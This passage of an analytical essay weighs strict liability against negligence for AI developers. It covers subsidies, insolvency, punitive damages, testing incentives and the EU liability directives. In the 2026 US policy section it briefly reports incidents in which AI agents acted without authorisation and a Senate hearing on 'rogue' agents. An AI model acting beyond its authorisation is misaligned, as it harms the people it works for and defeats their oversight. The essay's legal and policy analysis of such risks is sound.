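Shavell's answer, in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), is to combine strict liability with subsidies. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, likewise proposes grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of AI development that benefit outsiders. In the example, subsidies of 6 and 8 for the last two deployments would lead the company to make all four. Strict liability would still stop it from making a fifth whose benefits did not justify the risk, whereas negligence might not.

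Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could run such a scheme for a technology with so many unpredictable uses. He adds that a general subsidy would not solve the problem. If the company received a grant of 14 regardless of what it deployed, it would still lose 4 on the third deployment. The same applies to individual capabilities. A developer that must pay whenever someone misuses information about safe doses of a medicine has reason to make its model refuse questions about doses, however large its general subsidy. Only a subsidy for answering those questions would change that decision, and Ramakrishnan thinks no legislature is likely to enact one soon.

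Shavell and Weil have the better argument about the ideal policy. But a court cannot create subsidies, so it has to choose a liability rule for the world as it is, where Ramakrishnan's objection is serious. Under negligence, judges can also consider outside benefits when deciding what care was reasonable or whether to allow a type of claim at all.

### Strict liability for dangerous capabilities only

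One compromise would limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, and keep ordinary uses like sending emails under negligence. Ramakrishnan sees two obstacles in existing law. Courts have generally applied strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not those who sell them, so gun makers are not strictly liable for shootings. The most recent Restatement on the subject also excludes activities in common use. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in April 2026 that open-source models would match the hacking abilities of the company's newest model within 18 months. If he is right, dangerous models may soon be too common to qualify, which is the result Shavell objects to.

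Ramakrishnan's other doubts would apply even to a new statute. A model that can attack a power grid without human help is clearly dangerous, but the ability to find flaws in complicated software is useful to both attackers and defenders. To decide which models count as dangerous, a court would have to weigh risks against benefits, as it already does under negligence. If many dangerous models are already available, releasing another could help defenders more than attackers.

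American campaigners and politicians took up the question in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would treat the development and release of frontier models as ultrahazardous. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, linked growing interest in strict liability to incidents in which AI agents acted without authorisation. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill that Senator Josh Hawley promoted there would instead make developers liable for reckless design, a form of fault. Other senators were considering a duty to take reasonable steps against harm, Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring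 AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

Under strict liability, a developer can pay for the harm it causes only up to the value of its assets. A company that cannot pay full damages is called judgment-proof, and it has too little reason to prevent the largest accidents. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three safety regimes, and the table shows what each would cost in millions of dollars.

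| Safety regime | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

The comprehensive regime is best for society by a wide margin. But under strict liability the developer chooses the basic regime, because the developer can lose at most $5 billion, and a 1% chance of losing that is an expected loss of only $50 million.

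Negligence can give a developer a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. If courts treat the advanced regime as due care, the developer can spend $50 million on it and owe nothing after a catastrophe. That is cheaper than the basic regime, which costs $60 million including the risk of bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers could use this protection from liability to argue for more safety spending.

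His figures also do not support his claim that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime. With no safety measures at all, the developer expects to lose $100 million, so it will not spend $200 million to escape liability. A court applying the Hand formula correctly would require the comprehensive regime, because moving to it from the advanced regime costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm. The developer would ignore that standard and choose the basic regime, as it would under strict liability. Negligence therefore improves on strict liability here only if the court requires less care than is efficient.

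The difference between the rules also shrinks as developers get richer. On these figures, a company would choose the comprehensive regime under strict liability if it had more than $37.5 billion, and under a negligence rule that required it if it had more than $30 billion. The largest technology companies are worth far more than either amount. But Ramakrishnan also considers a developer choosing between a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage and a 1% risk of $5 trillion. If its assets are below $1 trillion, strict liability gives it no reason to prefer the $1 trillion risk.

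Weil has proposed two remedies. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes his plan to require liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurance works like extra assets, provided insurers charge less for safer models. For risks too large to insure, he would use punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) discusses his idea of making a developer pay these damages after a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe. The award would reflect the larger harm the developer had risked, since nobody could collect for that harm once it had happened.

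Suppose smaller accidents of this kind are ten times as likely as the catastrophe, and that better safety reduces both in proportion. The developer can pay only $5 billion of the $200 billion, so each award would have to be $19.5 billion to cover the other $195 billion. The developer could not pay that either, but it would now be 11 times as likely to lose everything, which raises its expected cost to $325 million with the advanced regime and $255 million with the comprehensive one. It would therefore choose the comprehensive regime, which it would not do under either liability rule alone.

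The remedy works only if smaller accidents happen first and the same precautions prevent both small and large accidents. Otherwise, a developer could eliminate the small failures without reducing the large risk. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has not happened. Current law limits the remedy too, because punitive damages usually require malice or reckless indifference, and the US Supreme Court has said that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* also suggests paying part of the awards into an AI safety fund, which would require legislation.

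### Testing and disclosure

A developer that investigates its model's dangers may create evidence for people who later sue it. They can use internal test results to help prove causation and to show that the developer knew of a risk, which can expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability makes the evidence of causation more damaging, because the developer must pay once causation is established, whereas under negligence it can still cite its testing as proof of care.

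This argument is strongest when harm is hard to trace. Suppose a developer can keep a model on its own servers, where it can record how people use it, or publish the model for anyone to copy. Expected harm is 8 if it keeps control and 12 if it publishes, but victims can trace only half the harm from the published version. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay 8 if it keeps control and 6 if it publishes, so it has reason to choose the more dangerous option. Under negligence, it would owe nothing if it kept control and took due care, and a court could find publication careless unless benefits such as independent safety research justified it.

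When victims can trace the harm, strict liability still gives a developer more reason than negligence does to look for risks beyond the accepted standard. But negligence suits can reveal information, because plaintiffs have to look for evidence of carelessness. The complaint in the Raine case alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. Ramakrishnan notes that plaintiffs would often look for such evidence under either rule, since it can increase damages. He concludes that liability alone will not produce enough testing and that government bodies or independent experts should oversee testing. Weil gives liability a larger role. He wrote his 2024 article in reply to Ramakrishnan and two co-authors, who had described tort law as mainly a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives.

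### Sharing liability with users

Operators and victims, as well as developers, can prevent AI accidents. Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi proposed a rule called manufacturer residual liability for such cases in *Liability for Robots II* (2022). Under this rule, operators and victims bear the losses that their own negligence causes. If neither was negligent, the manufacturer pays. Operators and victims therefore have reason to take care, while the manufacturer has reason to invest in safer designs. The price also includes the manufacturer's expected payments, so buyers take them into account.

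This rule avoids one of Ramakrishnan's objections to general strict liability. He imagines a university that carelessly adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis as a result. General strict liability could make the developer pay. Under the residual rule, the university would pay, and the developer would be liable only if the university had been careful.

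The rule works less well for deliberate misuse. If a hacker uses a model to attack a hospital, holding only the hacker liable does little good when he cannot be found or has no money, and it gives the developer little reason to prevent the attack. The rule also leaves developers paying for accidents that nobody could prevent, so the problems of external benefits and insolvency remain.

Others would vary the rule with the type of harm. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, asks what risk remains after everyone has taken care, who can reduce it and who can insure it. He would hold the provider of an AI financial adviser strictly liable for failing to carry out a trade properly, but not for a fall in the market. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, also recommend combining negligence, products liability, strict liability and special legislation. This combination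 fits the accident model, but courts would have to decide which category each new use belongs to.

### Liability and innovation

Opponents of strict liability often warn that it would slow innovation. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This reply is incomplete because developers don't receive all the benefits they create.

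In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that medical device patenting fell by about 15% on average in American states that limited damages in malpractice suits. The drop was largest in fields where doctors were most likely to face claims. Doctors who worry about lawsuits have reason to buy devices that make treatment safer, so reducing their liability can reduce demand for those inventions.

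Their later study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), found the opposite effect. Around 1990, failures of jaw and breast implants led to lawsuits against large companies that had supplied the materials. Some suppliers stopped selling to implant makers, and implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other medical devices. The suppliers' own patenting did not change significantly.

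Like those suppliers, a foundation model developer serves many industries and might withdraw from a risky one, such as medical advice, even if the service does more good than harm. But the chemical companies earned little from implants and could abandon them at little cost, while an AI developer may earn much of its income from risky uses. Neither study compares strict liability with negligence. Malpractice suits already depend on fault, and the suppliers had reason to fear legal costs even in cases they would win. The studies also count patents, which cannot show whether the lost inventions were worth more than the injuries avoided.

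## How was the theory used in the European Union's AI liability debate?

Lawmakers in the European Union also had to choose between strict liability and negligence, which European texts usually call fault-based liability. They and their advisers often used economic arguments, but most of these came from Calabresi and Shavell. Landes and Posner's claim about past judges played almost no part.

### From the expert group to the revised directive

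According to Li, Faure and Havu's *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (2022), an expert group set up by the European Commission, the EU's executive, said in 2019 that losses should fall on the cheapest cost avoider or on whoever could insure against them most cheaply. These may be different parties. For example, a hospital's insurance may already cover mistakes by a diagnostic system that only the developer can correct. In October 2020, the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems and fault-based liability for other operators. An operator controls a system in use and need not be its maker.

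The Commission proposed two directives on 28 September 2022. The AI Liability Directive would have helped victims who had to prove fault under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, presumed a breach of duty if a company refused, and in some cases presumed that the breach caused the harm. The second proposal revised the Product Liability Directive of 1985, which makes producers pay for harm from defective products even if the defect was not their fault.

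In 2025, the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The revised Product Liability Directive became law in 2024 and covers software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products marketed after that date. The 1985 rules continue to apply to older products.

### The citation of Landes and Posner

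The clearest reference to Landes and Posner is in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on AI Liability* (2022), a response to the proposed AI Liability Directive. The institute cites their 1981 article to support the statement that liability rules have "key social and economic functions". It does not use their thesis about judges, which would not have helped it because Landes and Posner thought efficient courts had made negligence the general rule.

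The institute wanted strict liability for high-risk systems and for general-purpose systems, which can do many different tasks. For other AI, it would have presumed operators at fault unless they proved otherwise. Its main economic argument was that courts cannot know the right level of care for a new technology. If a health chatbot encourages a patient to harm himself, a court applying a fault rule must decide how much testing would have been enough, although the developer knows far more about the system. Under strict liability, the court can skip that question, and the developer has reason to find the best precautions itself.

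This argument resembles Rizzo's and has a similar limit. The institute also applies it to risks that science does not yet understand, and the developer cannot identify the right level of care for those risks either.

The institute took this reasoning from the legal scholar Herbert Zech and from Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2021), in *EU liability rules for the age of artificial intelligence*. Google and Vodafone supported the project behind that work but were not responsible for its contents. Buiten and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion than the institute. They suggested considering strict liability for operators only in particular sectors or applications, with a lower standard of proof as an alternative.

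### Developers, operators and victims

Li and colleagues start by asking whose activity most needs limiting, a question they draw mainly from Shavell. They then ask who can best bear the risk. A loss may matter less to a large company than to an injured person, and the company can spread the cost among its customers through prices.

Li and colleagues conclude that developers should be strictly liable. Developers decide how a system works, know things about it that outsiders cannot easily find out, and often have the money to pay. But Li and colleagues limit this liability to risks that current science can predict, since they think liability for other risks would mostly discourage useful work. The Future of Life Institute takes nearly the opposite view, citing AI's surprising outputs as a reason for strict liability.

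The disagreement partly depends on what counts as predicting a risk. A developer may be unable to foresee a particular failure but still know that new models usually fail in some unexpected way. Liability would then give the developer a reason to release fewer models, or to release them more gradually. Li and colleagues use this same effect on activity to justify strict liability.

EU product law already had a similar limit, the development risk defence. A producer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when the product went on the market. The expert group wanted to remove this defence for AI producers. Li and colleagues replied that removing it would do more to compensate victims than to prevent accidents, and suggested separate compensation schemes instead.

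Li and colleagues distinguish between "frontend" and "backend" operators. A self-driving car's owner, who decides when and how to use the car, is a frontend operator. A company that continuously supplies the car with navigation data is a backend operator. Li and colleagues would make backend operators strictly liable whatever the system does. Frontend operators would be liable only for fault, unless the use was exceptionally dangerous and they had substantial control over it.

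Li and colleagues would spare most frontend operators from strict liability because it could discourage valuable activities. In the basic model, low risk alone does not cause this problem, because an operator who causes little harm pays little in damages. The worry makes sense if outsiders benefit from the activity or if small claims are expensive to handle. But both problems can also arise for backend operators of low-risk systems, and they would still hold those operators strictly liable.

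Their criticism of the search for one cheapest cost avoider is more convincing. The expert group and Parliament both proposed comparing how much control different operators had. But the car's owner can keep its software up to date, and the navigation company can keep its data accurate. If only one of them is liable, the other has too little reason to take care.

In *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (2022), Buiten, de Streel and Peitz give a numerical example of this problem. A sensor maker and a software company both have to be careful to keep a product safe. The risk of a €1 million accident is 5% if either is careless and 3% if both are careful, so their combined care prevents €20,000 of expected harm.

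Splitting the damages equally may not be enough. If care costs one company €14,000 and the other €4,000, both should take care, because the total of €18,000 is less than the €20,000 saved in expected damages. But the first company would save only €10,000 of that, so it would not spend the €14,000. Buiten and colleagues suggest making each company pay €400,000 after an accident that involves carelessness, because carelessness accounts for two-fifths of the 5% risk. Each company would then save €20,000 by taking care if the other did too. But a court would have to know the risk both with and without care, and they acknowledge that it often would not.

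They also caution that strict liability can weaken victims' reasons to protect themselves and discourage AI that is safer than what it replaces. Suppose a diagnostic system causes €6 of expected harm per patient, a careful doctor working without it causes €10, and the two cost the same to use. If the hospital is strictly liable for the system but liable only for negligence by the doctor, it saves €6 per patient by keeping the doctor, and each patient suffers €4 more expected harm. Carstensen's dog example has the same problem, because strict liability covers one activity while a more lenient rule covers the alternative.

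For rare failures that harm many people at once, Buiten and colleagues think strict liability is the more practical rule, since courts would struggle to calculate the actual and efficient levels of risk. They still oppose a general strict liability regime for high-risk AI. Their reasons are sensible, but they concern how to write legislation and don't come from the accident model. The risk of a general-purpose system depends on its use, so a list of high-risk systems is hard to write. Cars and medical devices already have their own safety rules, to which lawmakers could add liability rules.

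### Why the Commission chose easier proof

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) compared two options. The first would make claims easier to prove, and the second would also impose strict liability on professional operators of certain risky AI systems. The report scored each option from −5 to +5 on six criteria, relative to leaving the law unchanged.

| Criterion | Easier proof | Easier proof and strict liability |
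|---|---|---|
| Legal certainty | 4 | 3 |
| Preventing differences between national laws | 4 | 4 |
| Compensation and public trust | 4 | 4 |
| Efficiency | 4 | 4 |
| Coherence with other law | 4 | 3 |
| Proportionality | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 24 | 21 |

The Commission chose a third option, which was to ease proof first and reconsider strict liability later. This option and the other two had the same efficiency score, 24, so the Commission did not reject strict liability as more costly to society. Most of the relevant products were not yet on the market, so it could not say exactly which ones strict liability should cover. It also thought that easier proof might be enough, and that strict liability could treat AI more harshly than other technology doing the same job. Most businesses that answered its consultation opposed strict liability, and insurers had little data on AI accidents.

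The economic argument for easier proof is that a company that develops or uses an AI system can usually explain what went wrong at lower cost than the victim can. This applies the idea of the cheapest cost avoider to evidence. Easier proof also affects how much care companies take. In the earlier deployment example, standard testing costs $5,000 and an untested deployment causes $20,000 of expected harm. If victims prove fault in only one case in five, the company expects to pay $4,000 without testing, so it does not test. If easier proof raises victims' success rate to one in two, the company expects to pay $10,000 and has reason to test.

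Easier proof does not correct the company's activity level, so the company would still make all four deployments instead of the efficient two. The Commission mentioned incentives to prevent harm but focused on compensation and trust, and gave much less attention to how many AI systems companies would deploy.

The Commission's estimates suggest that strict liability would save more in legal costs than easier proof. Easier proof would save victims about €2,000 per case and cost defendants an extra €200 to €1,600, a net saving of €400 to €1,800. Strict liability would save victims about €2,500 and cost defendants an extra €100 to €1,500, a net saving of €1,000 to €2,400. This supports Carstensen's point that claims can be cheaper to resolve when nobody has to argue about fault. However, the figures rest largely on the Commission's assumptions because there were no court cases to measure.

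The Commission also expected annual liability insurance premiums across the EU to rise by €5 million to €16 million if it made claims easier to prove, and by €9 million to €27 million if it added strict liability without compulsory insurance. Much of this increase would cover losses that victims would otherwise bear, so it is mainly a transfer, which is not a social cost in the accident model.

A separate calculation for robot vacuum cleaners came closer to Landes and Posner's idea of efficiency. The Commission's researchers added up buyers' gains, sellers' profits and compensation for injured third parties, and estimated that making claims easier to prove would produce a total gain of €30 million to €54 million. This estimate is a poor guide for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe.

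### Was the product liability proposal really strict?

Officials often described the AI Liability Directive as fault-based and the Product Liability Directive as strict. Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, called this contrast "fictional" and proposed replacing both with a single regulation. The criticism makes economic sense, because victims must still prove under the Product Liability Directive that the product was defective. Li and colleagues likewise warn that its rule is far from strict liability in the economic sense.

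The rule's strictness depends on what courts treat as a defect. Buiten and colleagues recommend judging an AI system by its overall failure rate, because even a good system will sometimes cause harm. If courts accepted one serious error in every 10,000 diagnoses, a producer whose system met that standard would pay nothing for the remaining errors, just as under negligence. If every harmful error counted as a defect, the rule would be much closer to strict liability. Buiten and colleagues reject that approach because producers would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit.

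Hacker would use truly strict liability for high-risk systems that society does not expect to cause harm, such as autonomous vehicles and medical AI. He treats credit scoring differently because a scoring system is supposed to reject some applicants. Under strict liability, a lender would have to compensate even applicants whom the system had correctly identified as unable to repay. For these systems, he would let courts presume a defect and causation unless the company disproved them.

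The Future of Life Institute would apply strict liability to all general-purpose AI systems, whereas Hacker would apply the high-risk rules only when someone uses such a system for a high-risk purpose. Hacker's approach fits the accident model better when the danger comes from a particular use, but the institute's has an advantage when the original developer can prevent a failure that would otherwise appear in thousands of different products.

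### Rights and the distribution of losses

Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar, objects that violations of fundamental rights cannot be priced and traded against innovation. The accident model prices every harm, including these violations. Suppose a recruitment system unlawfully rejects women, and correcting it would cost more than the compensation they could claim. If that compensation measured the full harm, leaving the system as it is would be efficient under the model.

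Economists can answer that courts already award money for discrimination and that the awards may be too low. This answers only part of the objection, because a court that awards damages for discrimination does not give the employer permission to discriminate for a price. Lawmakers can forbid a practice and also compensate its victims, as they do with many crimes. Buiten and colleagues accept that people may have ethical objections to weighing costs and benefits, and that lawmakers could prohibit or limit some uses of AI.

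Li and colleagues explicitly leave out questions of distribution. This is a reasonable limit for an economic article, but distribution matters a great deal to victims. Under a negligence rule, people harmed by a careful company bear their own losses, and an economist who ignores distribution does not count this as a disadvantage in itself.

The European Commission had to consider how losses are distributed, because its stated aim was to give victims of AI the same protection as victims of other technologies. It rejected the idea that companies' interest in leaving victims uncompensated should decide public policy, and appealed to "principles of justice and fair compensation". On this point its reasoning is closer to Coleman's theory of corrective justice than to Landes and Posner's efficiency theory.

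### From common-law judges to European legislation

The accident model can be used in any legal system because it describes how people respond to costs. Landes and Posner's claim about judges does not extend to directives, which officials and legislators write after consulting interest groups. Whether a directive is efficient is therefore not a test of the claim.

Differences between national laws also make the effects of EU rules harder to predict. Li and Schütte point out in *The Proposed EU Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* that the proposal left the meaning of fault, damage and causation to member states. In France, a person who has a contract with an AI provider generally cannot sue that provider in tort, so the directive's help with evidence would not have applied. In Germany, such a person can often choose between a contract claim and a tort claim. The same directive could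 therefore have given a company different incentives to take care in each country.

Judges in civil-law countries start from a code or a directive, but they still shape liability rules. Buiten and colleagues report that national courts applying the 1985 directive had already made proof easier in technically complicated cases, for example by requiring producers to disclose information. A defender of Landes and Posner could argue that these courts were placing the burden on the party that could provide evidence at the lowest cost. But a judge could have made the same decision because it seemed unfair to ask claimants for evidence that only the producer had.
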